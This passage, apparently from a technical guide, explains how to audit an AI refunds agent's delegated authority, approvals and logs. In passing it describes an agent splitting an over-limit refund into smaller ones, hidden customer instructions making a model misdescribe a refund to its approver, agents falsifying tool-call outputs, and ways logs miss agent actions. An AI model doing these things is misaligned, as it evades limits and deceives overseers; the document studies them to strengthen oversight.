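A second exchange preserves the chain. The refunds agent calls the lookup agent with a token that is valid only there. The lookup agent sends this token to the authorization server with proof of its own identity, and receives a new token for the order database. The relevant claims are:

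```json
{
  "sub": "dana@shop.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "lookup-agent-v3",
    "act": { "sub": "refunds-agent-v14" }
  },
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example",
  "scope": "orders.read"
}
```

The outer `act` claim identifies the agent making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent that called it. Under the standard, the database must ignore the inner claim when authorizing the query, so it considers only Dana and the lookup agent. If the refunds agent should not obtain certain records through a helper, the authorization server has to enforce this when it issues the token.

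South calls the narrowing of permissions at each step "scope attenuation" and compares two ways to do it. Token exchange requires contacting a central server each time, which adds delay but lets one organisation set the policy and cancel access. With token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, an agent can make a more restricted copy of its token without contacting the issuer. This suits agents spread across many organisations, but if the user withdraws permission, there is no clear way to cancel all the copies. A shop with two agents and one authorization server has little reason to accept that drawback.

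Some chains include a system that does not accept OAuth tokens. When the architecture for a proposed standard on agent auditing went out for comment in May 2026, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses cookies, API keys or custom session tokens. The shop's gateway, for example, pays refunds with a static key, so the payment log will identify that key but not Dana or the chain of agents. If the gateway keeps the full chain in its own log, the run identifier in the payment's metadata connects that log to the payment record.

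### Runs with no user present

Suppose the shop also runs the refunds agent at 02:00 every night to refund returns that the warehouse has just checked in. No employee requests these refunds individually, so the agent should act under its own authority. The ledger should identify the schedule and the person who approved it. If the developers had the agent use Dana's stored token instead, the log would attribute the refunds to Dana, who did not request them.

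*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft for discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), allows for runs that involve only machines, where the original authority can belong to a program.

It is different if Dana tells the agent on Friday to refund a customer when the parcel arrives, and it arrives on Sunday. Dana did ask for this refund, so delegation is appropriate, but a five-minute token from Friday has expired. The standard allows the server to issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new tokens, when an agent must keep working after the user has left. The log should then record the times of both Dana's instruction and the refund. The server should also recheck Dana's permissions on Sunday. If Dana changed departments on Saturday, someone else should approve the refund.

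One agent may do both kinds of work in the same night, so the shop needs to record the authority for each action rather than once per agent in its list of agents.

### Showing that a person approved an action

A refund of £120 is over the agent's limit, so a person has to approve it during the run. One standard method for getting this approval is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent's software sends the authorization server a permission request that names the support manager as the approver. The request can include a "binding message" that describes the action. The manager receives a notification on a phone and approves or refuses, while the agent carries on with other work. The software receives a token if the manager approves, or an error if the manager refuses or the request times out.

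Auth0 recommends logging the whole sequence, from the request to its approval, refusal or expiry, with a run identifier so that an auditor can connect the approval with the later action.

If the agent makes two £120 refunds in the same run, a run identifier is not enough to show which one the manager approved. A record that the manager approved "refund.create" at 14:05 would fit either. The sample approval record from Kühlewind and Birkholz has the same weakness. It contains the user who approved, the time, the old scope (reading a calendar), the new scope (reading and writing) and a reference to an earlier event. An auditor can tell from this that a user allowed the agent to add appointments, but not which appointment the user had in mind. The linked record of the conversation might show this, if someone kept it.

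To show that the manager approved this particular refund, the shop's record needs:

- the manager's identity, and the rule that allowed the manager to approve a refund of this size on that date
- the exact tool call, including the order, amount, currency and destination of the money
- the text that the manager saw on the phone
- the times of the request and the decision, and the time at which the approval lapses
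- the run, the agent version and the user who asked for the refund
- the number of times the agent may use the approval, normally once
- the payment company's identifier for the refund, which the gateway adds afterwards.

The gateway should compare the agent's call with the approved one before paying, and reject the call if they differ. If the agent changes the amount from £120 to £125, the manager has to decide again. Ordinary code should write the approval message on the manager's phone directly from the tool call. If the model writes it, a customer's hidden instructions could lead the model to describe a £120 refund as a £12 one, and the manager would approve the refund believing it was for £12.

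Even a complete record cannot prove that the manager read the message. South gives the example of an agent that manages an advertising budget and turns one instruction into hundreds of changes within seconds. Nobody can review that many requests, so people start to approve them by reflex. Forty approvals in two minutes would suggest that someone was approving requests this way.

South's alternatives include approving a policy in advance, such as a spending limit, and asking a person only about unusual actions. If a policy permitted the refund, the ledger should record the version of that policy and not list the refund as approved by a person.

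Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South also describes, covers both arrangements with signed documents. The user signs an "intent mandate" for the general instruction and a "cart mandate" for the specific purchase. If the user has authorised the task beforehand, the agent may generate the cart mandate itself, provided the purchase meets the conditions exactly. An auditor who finds a cart mandate therefore has to check whether the person or the agent produced it.

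### The state of the standards

South concludes that existing OAuth methods work well when a single organisation controls the agent and its tools and the user is present. They may fall short when agents cross between organisations or work long after the user's request. The shop is mostly in the first situation, so it can build its delegation on the 2020 standard without waiting for a new one.

The draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications provide the `act` claim but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token or to classify each actor's type. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft illustrates the problem. Its text makes a human user the subject of every token in a run, but its sample token has the agent as the subject and lists the user in a separate chain. The draft describes its field names as placeholders.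 Until the standards settle, an auditor should ask which field holds the person's name.

Several groups are working on replacements or extensions. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals, both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. The IETF's OAuth group held a series of online meetings in September 2026 to examine whether its long-standing assumptions still hold for software that acts with less human involvement. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) notes that a proposal does not become a standard because the group has discussed it.

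The work closest to the shop's problem concerns audit records. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). Kühlewind argued that existing logs and authorization systems each capture part of what happens but offer no common way to establish who initiated an action across several services, under which authority, and how permissions changed along the way. The IETF declined the request in July.

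IETF 127 in San Francisco held an exploratory session with the same aim in November. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions. It set aside time for the difference between logging and auditing, for privacy, and for three use cases: end users, companies setting up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. The longest item was a half-hour open discussion of the scope and charter of a possible group.

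The architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz drafted earlier has four types of record. Interaction records cover prompts and approvals, action records cover calls to other systems, delegation records cover authority passed from one party to another, and authorization transition records cover changes in permission. An auditor could replay the authorization transition records to find out what an agent was allowed to do at 14:07. These four types are sensible for the shop to copy, but the draft is an individual proposal that expires in March 2027, so the shop should expect the field names to change.

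### Identifying the people behind agents

A record that links an agent to its user can also expose the user's private information. Flanagan considers someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview they are keeping from their employer. An airline that tracks visits to its website learns that somebody looked at flights. If the agent's instructions and delegation records travel with its requests, the companies involved could also learn about the medical condition and the interview. Identifiers that stay the same across services would let those companies combine what they know.

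Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge this risk in their design, because the identifier that lets an auditor follow a chain of agents also lets others track the user. Even if they contain no names, the records that leave a company can reveal roughly how large a task was and how many parties took part.

One reply is that a service often needs proof of authority rather than a name. Flanagan notes that an agent can show it has permission without revealing who gave it. Jones and colleagues likewise tell organisations to put only necessary data in tokens, and mention anonymous or pseudonymous users as an option. Cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs go further by letting an agent prove, for example, that it is authorised to read medical data without disclosing its identity. South considers these methods promising but still hard to combine with existing identity standards and regulations.

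Simpler measures are available now. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier for the same chain, encrypting identifiers so that only chosen auditors can read them, or replacing the whole chain with a meaningless code when a request leaves the organisation. In the last case, the payment company would receive a code such as "r-58213", and only the shop could link it to Dana, the refunds agent and a particular run.

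The privacy objection is much stronger for someone whose personal assistant works across dozens of companies than for Dana, who makes refunds at work and whose employer has good reason to know about them. But the payment company does not need Dana's email address to process a refund. Sending a code instead keeps Dana's name from outsiders and still lets the shop's auditors trace the £80, provided the shop protects the table that links codes to people and keeps it as long as the logs that depend on it.

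## Deciding what each run record contains

The shop can now find the refunds agent in the payment log and Dana in the gateway's log. To check a refund against its own rules, the shop also needs a run ledger with the right fields. If it logs only what the agent's software produces by default, it will discover the gaps during its first investigation, when it is too late to fill them. It should instead write down its rules and record what an auditor would need to know to check each one.

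### From a rule to a list of fields

One of the shop's rules is that refunds above £100 need prior approval. To check a £120 refund against it, an auditor needs these fields:

| Part of the rule | What the auditor has to establish | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| "refunds" | Whether the agent paid the money or only tried to | Tool, result, the payment service's identifier for the refund |
| "above £100" | How large the refund was, and what the limit was that day | Amount, currency, version of the permission policy |
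| "prior" | Whether the approval came before the payment | Time of the approval, time of the payment request |
| "approval" | Who approved, whether they had the right to, and what they approved | Approver, the rule that let them approve, the approved tool call |

The run record should include the time of each approval. Without it, the auditor can't tell whether the manager approved a refund before or after the agent paid it. The record should also include the currency, because a refund of €110 may be above or below a £100 limit depending on the exchange rate. The shop should record the rate it used or set a separate limit for each currency.

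Listing the fields also reveals gaps in the rule. If the limit applies to each order, refunds of £80 and £40 on the same order together exceed it. The ledger must then record the order number, and the auditor needs every other refund on that order, including those from the nightly job and the warehouse program. The shop has to decide whether the limit applies to each order before it chooses the fields.

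Dana's £80 refund was under the limit, so the approval rule would not have caught it. A second rule, allowing the agent to refund only goods the customer has returned, would have caught it. To check compliance with that rule, an auditor needs the list of returned items that the agent was using. Nian and colleagues point out that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. The refund's entry should therefore refer to the lookup that supplied the list. This reference shows that the model had the list when it proposed the refund, but not that the list influenced the amount.

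An empty field and a missing field mean different things. If every entry has an approval field and the one for a £150 refund contains "none", the refund broke the rule. If the ledger has no approval field, nobody can tell whether it did, as with the payment log earlier. Nian and colleagues describe a similar open problem, in which their measure of coverage cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase. The shop only needs to ensure that its software writes "none" whenever there was no approval and that no logging tool drops empty values to save space.

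The shop can test its list of fields by writing the rule as a short program that returns "complied", "violated" or "undecidable". It then runs the program on a few invented entries, including a late approval and a refund in euros. If the program returns "undecidable" for any entry, the list is missing a field.

### Why more events can't replace a missing field

Nian and colleagues give a short proof of the result mentioned earlier, that a field recorded nowhere makes a rule undecidable. Call the set of fields that a rule requires F. Some steps in a run could supply those fields, here the manager's approval and the payment. For each such step s, let R(s) be the fields that an auditor can recover about it from all the log entries together. To decide the rule, the auditor needs every required field to appear somewhere:

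F ⊆ R(s₁) ∪ R(s₂) ∪ … ∪ R(sₙ)

If a required field is missing from all of these sets, it is also missing from their union, so the condition fails and the rule is undecidable. For example, if the shop logs the amount and time of every refund but never the approver, the union will still lack an approver no matter how many more refunds the shop logs this way.

Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the meaning of "required". It is useful mainly as a warning to people who judge a log by its size. It needs two qualifications when applied to real refunds.

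The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If a run contains two £120 refunds and the ledger has an approver for only one, the union includes an approver, but the auditor still can't decide whether the other refund complied. The shop should therefore test each refund separately.

The proposition is also too strict in some cases. Read literally, it makes even a £40 refund undecidable if the ledger doesn't record approvals, although the amount alone shows that the refund needed no approval. In practice, the missing field would affect only refunds above £100.

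Nian and colleagues also measure missing events separately from missing fields. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields that the recorded entries contain. Suppose the shop makes 200 refunds in a month. A ledger with an entry for every refund but only two of eight necessary fields in each has 100% coverage and 25% fidelity. A ledger with complete entries for 100 of them has 50% coverage and 100% fidelity. An auditor may be unable to check any large refund with the first ledger, but can check half of them with the second.

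If a run record omits a field, an auditor can recover it only if some trace of it survives in another record. The auditor should therefore look outside the ledger too. For example, the service that sent an approval request to a manager's phone may have kept its own log.

### A complete record of one refund

On 10 November, Dana asks the agent to refund £120 for a returned coffee machine. The amount is over the agent's limit, and the support manager approves it. The ledger entry might look like this:

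```json
{
  "record_id": "rec-90417",
  "run_id": "run-5531",
  "execution_id": "exec-9022",
  "parent_run_id": null,
  "agent": "refunds-agent",
  "agent_version": "14",
  "model_reported": "example-model-2026-09",
  "user": "dana@shop.example",
  "authority": "delegated",
  "credential_id": "paykey-refunds-v14",
  "permission_policy": "refund-policy-37",
  "tool": "refund.create",
  "arguments": {
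    "order": "4582", "amount": "120.00", "currency": "GBP"
  },
  "arguments_hash": "sha256:8f1c...",
  "inputs": ["rec-90412"],
  "attempt": 1,
  "retry_of": null,
  "decision": {
    "outcome": "allowed",
    "rule": "approval-above-limit",
    "made_by": "refund-gateway"
  },
  "approval": {
    "status": "granted",
    "id": "appr-771",
    "approver": "support-manager-02"
  },
  "result": { "status": "succeeded", "payment_id": "re-20881" },
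  "times": {
    "requested": "2026-11-10T10:14:05Z",
    "approved": "2026-11-10T10:16:40Z",
    "sent": "2026-11-10T10:16:41Z",
    "finished": "2026-11-10T10:16:42Z"
  },
  "trace": "trace-5531"
}
```

The run identifier covers the whole task, from Dana's request to the end. The execution identifier covers one uninterrupted stretch of work on it. If the server restarts while the manager is deciding, the agent resumes the same run under a new execution identifier, so an auditor can tell during which stretch the agent made the payment. The parent run field is empty because Dana started the run. When the refunds agent starts the lookup agent, the lookup agent's entries have `run-5531` as their parent run.

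The version number should determine which model is used, but a provider may answer with a different model from the one requested, so the entry includes the model name that the provider returned. The user and authority fields summarise the delegation described earlier.

The `credential_id` field holds the payment key's label, never the key itself, because many people may be able to read the ledger and any of them could use a key they found there. The shop should leave out delegated tokens for the same reason, even if they expire after five minutes.

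The arguments include the values that the shop's rules depend on. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the complete call, including a note to the customer that the ledger omits. `inputs` points to the lookup that found the returned goods, and `trace` points to the detailed record of the run.

The decision, the approval and the result have separate fields because they come from different sources. The gateway's code allowed the call, the manager approved it, and the payment service carried it out. If the shop combined them in one "status" field, a reader couldn't tell whether "approved" meant that a person had agreed or that a program's checks had passed. The approval identifier links to a fuller record, which contains the exact call and the message on the manager's phone.

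### Permissions at the time of the action

The ledger has to contain the permissions that applied to each call, or enough information to reconstruct them. Suppose the shop raises the agent's limit to £150 on 1 December, and two weeks later an auditor finds a £120 refund from November that nobody approved. The refund complies with the current policy but broke the one in force in November. If the shop had instead lowered the limit to £50, the auditor might wrongly report every £80 refund from November as a violation.

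Copying the whole policy into every entry makes each entry complete but repeats the same text thousands of times. Recording a version number instead takes less space, but it works only if the organization keeps every version and never edits one after using it. Storing a hash of each version beside its number would reveal a later edit, although nobody could recover the original text from the hash.

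Whether a call could go ahead depended on the agent's policy, Dana's own limit, the countries Dana may handle and the credential's scope. The shop can keep a dated history of each, or the gateway can write the resulting limits, such as "limit £100, UK orders only", into the entry. The second is easier to read, but an auditor who suspects the gateway calculated the limit wrongly still needs the histories.

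NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in a restricted environment. According to NVIDIA's *Which agent runtime lets me replay or review all policy decisions* (2026), it logs every attempt to open an outside connection, with the destination, the program that made the attempt and whether the policy allowed it. It also keeps a separate history of when each policy version became active. Administrators can change the policy during a run, so the shop should likewise record the policy version for each call instead of once per run.

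NVIDIA presents the combination as enough to reconstruct exactly which permissions were in effect. That is plausible for network connections, but an entry with only a destination and a port looks the same for an £8 refund and an £800 one, so the shop would still need its gateway to record the amount and the refund policy.

### Refused calls, retries and failures

An agent that is over its limit can split a large refund into smaller ones, as described earlier. Suppose it also has a connection problem on the way:

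| Call | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund £120 | Refused, no approval | Gateway never sent it |
| 2. Refund £80 | Allowed | Unknown, the request timed out |
| 3. Refund £80, retry of call 2 | Allowed | Succeeded |
| 4. Refund £40 | Allowed | Succeeded |

If the ledger contained only successful calls, the auditor would find two ordinary refunds. The refusal shows that the agent first tried to pay the full £120. Call 2 needs the result "unknown" because the payment service may have paid the £80 before the connection failed. If the ledger recorded that call as "failed", an auditor might not check whether the customer received £200 in total. The link from call 3 to call 2 shows that the agent was retrying the £80 payment, and the payment log shows whether the service paid it once or twice.

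The record of a refusal should also include the reason. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format for agents with nine reason codes, for cases such as a missing permission, a revoked agent and a repeated request. None covers a missing approval or an amount over a limit, so the shop would have to add its own codes, which the format allows.

Sharif also requires each entry to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. A refusal that appears in the log only afterwards is poor evidence that anything stopped the action. For high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, the format requires an entry before any payment and expects a linked entry after it. The shop could do the same for refunds whether or not the Act treats its agent as high-risk. If the server crashes after the gateway sends a request, the first entry survives and shows that someone needs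 to check whether the payment went through. The sample record above would then combine two entries.

### Metadata or full content

The shop has to keep Dana's message to check whether Dana typed £30 or £80, because even a detailed ledger entry does not show this. Recording full content means keeping such messages, the model's replies, the tool arguments and the tool results. Recording metadata means keeping facts about them, such as who sent a message and when, which tool the agent called and how the call ended.

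Metadata takes up little space. Sharif estimates 800 to 2,000 bytes for an entry with optional fields, so an agent that produces 10,000 entries a day would need at most about 7 GB a year. Storing 100 kilobytes of conversation with each entry would add about 365 GB a year. Many companies could afford that, and privacy is usually the stronger objection to storing conversations. Customers who explain a return may mention an illness or a death in the family, and a ledger that many staff can search is a bad place for such details. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with the data-minimisation principle in the EU's data protection law. They list possible remedies, including redaction and selective recording, but do not establish which would preserve enough detail for an audit.

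Hashing a tool's arguments doesn't remove the need to decide whether to keep them. Sharif's format bars raw inputs and outputs from the record and stores a hash of the arguments. If the shop keeps the original call elsewhere, an auditor can hash that copy and confirm that nobody changed it. But the hash doesn't contain the refund amount, so without the original, an auditor can't search for every refund above £100.

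A hash also doesn't reliably hide short, predictable values. There are only 10,000 possible refunds from £0.01 to £100.00, so someone who knows the order number and the format of the call can hash the call with each amount and see which one matches. Sharif reports that preparing and hashing a record takes about 0.11 milliseconds in total, so trying all 10,000 would take roughly a second. A keyed hash also depends on a secret, which prevents anyone without the secret from guessing values this way.

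The shop can store each field according to what its rules require. The amount, currency, order number and approver belong in the ledger as plain values. Dana's message and the customer's emails belong in the trace, which fewer people can read and which is deleted sooner, while the ledger entry holds a reference and a hash. The deletion date matters because the accounts team took nearly a month to notice the £80 refund, and if the shop deletes messages after two weeks, it won't be able to check what Dana typed.

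### OpenClaw's audit ledger

OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI assistant, has an unusually well-documented metadata ledger. According to the project's *Audit history*, OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, records by default when each agent run and tool action starts and finishes. It can also record metadata about messages the agent receives and sends, but this is off by default.

Each entry records the agent, run, action, time and status. Statuses in OpenClaw's *Audit records* include "blocked", "timed out" and "unknown" as well as success and failure. An administrator can list every failed run of one agent, or everything in a single run, with one command. The ledger never stores prompts, messages, tool arguments or tool results.

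An auditor therefore couldn't tell from this ledger alone whether the agent had followed the shop's approval rule. The amount of a refund is one of the tool's arguments, so a £12 refund and a £1,200 refund would produce the same entries. A rule that the agent must never call the refund tool would be easier to check, because any entry for that tool would show a violation. But the lack of an entry would not establish compliance. OpenClaw warns that "absence of a row proves nothing", since the ledger can lose entries in a crash or when its queue of unwritten entries is full, and some messages bypass it.

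OpenClaw separates the run from the execution. Each accepted request gets a new execution identifier, while several executions may share one run identifier, which is a looser grouping than a run of the refunds agent. When an administrator asks who was behind a run, the software gives an explicit label to each kind of gap in the evidence:

| Label | Meaning | How it could arise at the shop |
|---|---|---|
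| Unknown | The software has no record of the run, or can't read the identity record it expected | Someone looks up the run after its entries have expired |
| Unsupported | The ledger shows the run but has no identity record for it | Identity recording was off on 3 November |
| Ambiguous | Several executions share the run identifier | Two of Dana's requests fall under one identifier |
| Unattributed | The identity record names no usable person or program as the source | Dana signed in with a password that the whole team uses |
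| Attribution-only | The record identifies the source, but no access decision depended on it | The agent acted for Dana but under its own permissions |

For an ambiguous run, the software lists up to 50 candidate executions and asks the administrator to choose, rather than picking the latest one. A registered device never counts as a person. When an agent handles several chat messages together, the record names a participant only if every message provably came from that participant. If Dana and a colleague had both instructed the agent in a shared channel, the label would be "unknown". An auditor may find these answers frustrating, but a guess that Dana made the request would be worse, because nobody reading it later would know it was a guess.

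OpenClaw also has separate codes for approval requests that a reviewer refused, that expired, that were interrupted by a restart, or that could not reach a reviewer. All four outcomes stop the action, but only the first means that a person considered the request and refused it. The software links an approval to an execution only if their stored identifiers match exactly, never because their times are close.

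Most of this detail is unavailable in a standard installation because identity recording is off until an administrator enables it and restarts the Gateway. With the default settings, the shop could tell that an agent ran at 14:06, called the refund tool and finished, but it could not learn from the identity record that Dana had made the request. Enabling the feature in December would not add the missing names to November's runs.

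Entries also disappear quickly. Queries return nothing older than 30 days, and the ledger holds at most 100,000 rows. A run with five tool calls produces 12 rows, two for the run and ten for the calls. At 1,000 such runs a day, the ledger would fill up in just over eight days. Even with fewer runs, queries would stop returning the entries for the £80 refund of 3 November soon after 3 December, only days after the accounts team found the error.

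OpenClaw describes its ledger as a tool for debugging and operational review, and directs anyone who needs a lossless archive for compliance to an external system. The shop could copy the ledger's event types, separate identifiers and labels for missing evidence, but would need to add amounts and keep the entries for much longer.

### OpenTelemetry and the Agent Audit Trail draft

If every supplier names its fields differently, an auditor has to learn a new format for each agent. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for data about running software, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out names for data about agents. A span is a timed record of one operation, such as starting an agent or calling a tool, and linked spans form a trace.

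OpenTelemetry's conventions include the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the requested model, the model that replied, token counts and the type of any error. The agent's version is required only "when available". Messages and the agent's instructions are left out unless someone opts in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. The *Gen AI* list of fields also includes a tool call's identifier, arguments and result.

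Sharif's Agent Audit Trail is designed for auditing rather than debugging. Its August 2026 version requires 12 fields, including the agent's version, the session, the action type, the outcome and whether the software wrote the entry before or after the action. It also links entries with hashes to make later changes detectable.

| What the shop needs | OpenTelemetry | Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|
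| Run | Trace, and a conversation identifier when available | Mandatory session identifier |
| Agent version | When available | Mandatory |
| Requesting user | No field in the agent conventions | No field, only an identifier for a person who overrides an action |
| Credential identifier | No field | Only the kind of credential, such as an API key |
| Policy version | No field | Optional reference to the policy behind a decision |
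| Tool arguments | Full arguments possible | Hash only |
| Approval by a person | No field | Entries for escalations and overrides, but no separate approval field |
| Outcome | Type of error, if any | Mandatory, with optional reasons for a refusal |

TinyFish, a technology company, says OpenTelemetry has these gaps because it was designed for developers rather than auditors. It records which build of an agent failed, but not who authorised the agent. The shop can fill many of the gaps with its own fields, such as `shop.approval.id`, but auditors elsewhere will not recognise the names.

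Sharif's draft would not be enough for the shop's approval rule either. In its worked example, a £500 transfer, the arguments of the payment call appear only as a hash. The £500 appears in a separate entry, in a field for the estimated cost of the action, but another developer could reasonably use that field for the cost of running the model and enter two pence. The example also contains a decision of type "approve", made under a payment policy, with a confidence of 0.97. No person appears in the example, but a hurried auditor could mistake this decision for a person's approval.

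Another entry in the example shows why auditors should verify the before-or-after field. The entry, for a sanctions check, is marked as written before the check ran, yet it gives the check's duration as 145 milliseconds, which could not have been known until the check finished.

Neither format is settled. OpenTelemetry labels its agent conventions "Development". Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model provider. According to TrueFoundry, version 1.42.0 then moved the definitions to a separate repository. Existing tools that follow version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep using the old names until a developer opts in to the new ones. Two agents at the same shop may therefore use different names for the same field, and a search for one name will miss the other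 agent's runs. The shop should store the convention version with each entry and translate the field names into its own set before an auditor needs them.

The Agent Audit Trail is even less settled. Its subtitle calls it "A Standard Logging Format", but it is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, and not a standard. It expires on 19 February 2027, and people may cite it only as work in progress. One mandatory field, the agent's trust level, depends on definitions in another draft by the same author. A supplier that advertises compliance with the format is following one person's proposal, so the shop should ask for a sample entry and check it against the shop's own list of fields.

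## Capturing every run and checking for gaps

A good list of fields helps only with the refunds that reach the ledger. A refund can be missing because the software crashed before writing the entry, the agent reached the payment service by an unrecorded route, or someone removed the entry. A missing refund looks the same in the ledger as one that never happened, so the shop has to record actions in more than one place and compare the records.

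### Four places to record an action

When Dana asks for a refund, the shop can get evidence from what the agent reports, such as "I have refunded £30", or from the harness, the software that runs the agent and passes messages between the model and its tools. The gateway and the payment service can also keep records.

| Recording point | What it can record | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
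|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | What the agent told Dana, and the reasons it gave | Anything the agent leaves out or gets wrong | The agent, or a customer whose hidden instructions it follows |
| The software that runs the agent | Dana's message, the model's replies, tool calls, results and retries | Steps inside a script that the agent runs, and uses of the payment key elsewhere | Developers and administrators, and the agent if it can write to the log |
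| The gateway | The exact request, the policy decision and refused calls | Calls that go around it, and the outcome if the connection drops | Whoever administers the gateway |
| The target system | Every refund it made under the key, whichever program sent the request | Calls that the gateway refused, Dana's request and the approval | The payment company, but not the shop or its agent |

A record that the agent can write is weak evidence, because the agent may falsify it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, August 2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found deliberately falsified tool-call outputs in more than 7% of the agent transcripts they examined at OpenAI.

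The harness's log is better, provided the agent can't edit it, but it still depends on the harness working properly. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites a test by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a harness's log about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none, while a log outside the harness flagged all 28. A hash chain can reveal edits to existing entries, but a faulty harness can build a valid chain from false or incomplete entries.

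Logs can also miss actions that an agent takes inside a script. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, gave an agent a tool that could run many operations in one call. The agent performed 86% of its 1,283 actions through this tool, but the harness and gateway logs showed only one call for each script. If the refunds agent could write a script that refunds 40 orders, the shop would need to send each of the 40 requests through the gateway separately to log every refund.

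The target system's record is the hardest for the agent to falsify, but not every target keeps a history. The payment service lists each refund, whereas a customer database may store only the current delivery address. If the agent changes an address and then changes it back, that database shows no trace of either change.

Two logs can also fail together. In a live test, Theodoro shut down the two relays that carried the agents' telemetry and the receiving systems' access logs, then restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions appeared in neither log and left no sign in the final data. Each run lasted only about two minutes, so the outage was severe, and the shop should expect a much lower loss rate. But if its harness and gateway send their logs through the same collector, one fault can remove both records of a refund.

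The shop should take the context from the harness, the exact request and approval from the gateway, and the outcome from the payment service, and link them by the run identifier. It can keep the agent's own account in the trace as evidence of what the agent told Dana.

### Faithful recording in the IETF draft

Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft architecture also provides a way to check whether an agent's records match what it did. Each participant records its own part, and each tool or service records the request as it arrived, regardless of how the agent described it. If the agent's record shows £30 and the payment service's shows £80, the auditor can see the conflict.

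The draft treats the agent as untrusted and the audit store, which collects the records, as only partly trusted. It relies on the services' own records to corroborate those in the store. An agent's records of its own actions can still be useful telemetry, but according to the draft, they can't by themselves give a third party evidence that nobody can later disown.

However, the draft allows weaker arrangements. The process that hosts an agent may do the recording, or each agent may run its own audit store and send its records to the agents it works with. The draft acknowledges that these require more trust in the operator or make collusion easier. An auditor should therefore ask who operates each recorder, even if a supplier follows this architecture.

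A record may also include attestation, which is signed evidence of what software was running and how it was configured. Attestation can help an auditor detect a modified recorder, but even an unmodified recorder can miss actions.

The architecture doesn't protect against a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who collude across all the roles. The second limit matters to the shop because it runs the harness, the gateway and the ledger itself. If one administrator controls all three, the payment company's log is the only independent record of a refund.

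The current version dates from 7 September 2026 and replaces *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (May 2026). The new title omits "AI", and the architecture now also covers other complex automated work.

### What to do when logging fails

Suppose the gateway is ready to send a refund but the ledger's database does not respond. The gateway can "fail open" and send the refund without a record, or "fail closed" and block it, in which case a logging fault stops all refunds.

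To fail closed reliably, the gateway must write the entry, wait for the database to save it to disk, and only then send the refund. If it sends the refund first and writes the entry in the background, a crash between the two steps loses the record.

In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested this order in Oathpost, a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may proceed. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including database crashes, network failures and full storage, and ran each test five times. These tests and five runs without faults produced 155,946 requests. Shaw compared each request with the stored records and found a record of every decision the service had returned.

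Shaw then turned off PostgreSQL's `synchronous_commit` setting, so the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Over five crashes, the ledger lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each crash. The hash chain still verified every time because the missing entries were the newest ones, which left a shorter but valid chain. Teams that use PostgreSQL should check that `synchronous_commit` is on.

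An entry written before an action doesn't prove that the action happened. In the fault tests, 287 requests had a recorded decision, but the client never received an answer. Another 4,548 answers arrived after Oathpost's client software would have timed out at two seconds. This is another reason to keep the decision and the result in separate fields.

Calls that fail open can still leave evidence. When a call runs without a decision, Oathpost's client can write a "gap marker" to its local disk and deliver it later. Shaw tested this with 17,810 calls, during normal operation and three kinds of crash. Every fail-open call that ran left a decision record or a marker, and no fail-closed call ran without recorded permission. But 65 calls left both a record and a marker, so adding the two totals would count those calls twice.

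The choice should depend on how hard the action is to undo and how much harm a delay would cause:

| Action | If the ledger is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the returns policy | Proceed and leave a marker | It changes nothing and exposes no personal data |
| Refund £30 | Refuse and try again later | The money is hard to recover, and the customer can usually wait an hour |
| Send customer records to another company | Refuse | Nobody can reliably take the data back |
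| Freeze an order that looks fraudulent | Proceed and leave a marker | Waiting could cost more than a missing record, and staff can release the order |

Oathpost fails open by default, even for roles whose policies it otherwise enforces. An auditor should therefore check whether each action is set to fail open in the running system.

Failing closed also limits speed. On a laptop, Oathpost sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer organisation while answering 99% of requests within half a second. That is more than enough for a shop that makes a few hundred refunds a month. A slow database is a bigger risk. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each round trip between the service and its database, only about 12% of the requests sent during the slowdown received a decision. A shop that fails closed therefore has to maintain its ledger as carefully as its payment system.

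### Delay and false alarms at the gateway

A gateway adds some delay even when everything works. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, their own interception tool, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, and that only about one call in 100 was delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so Dana would not notice the difference.

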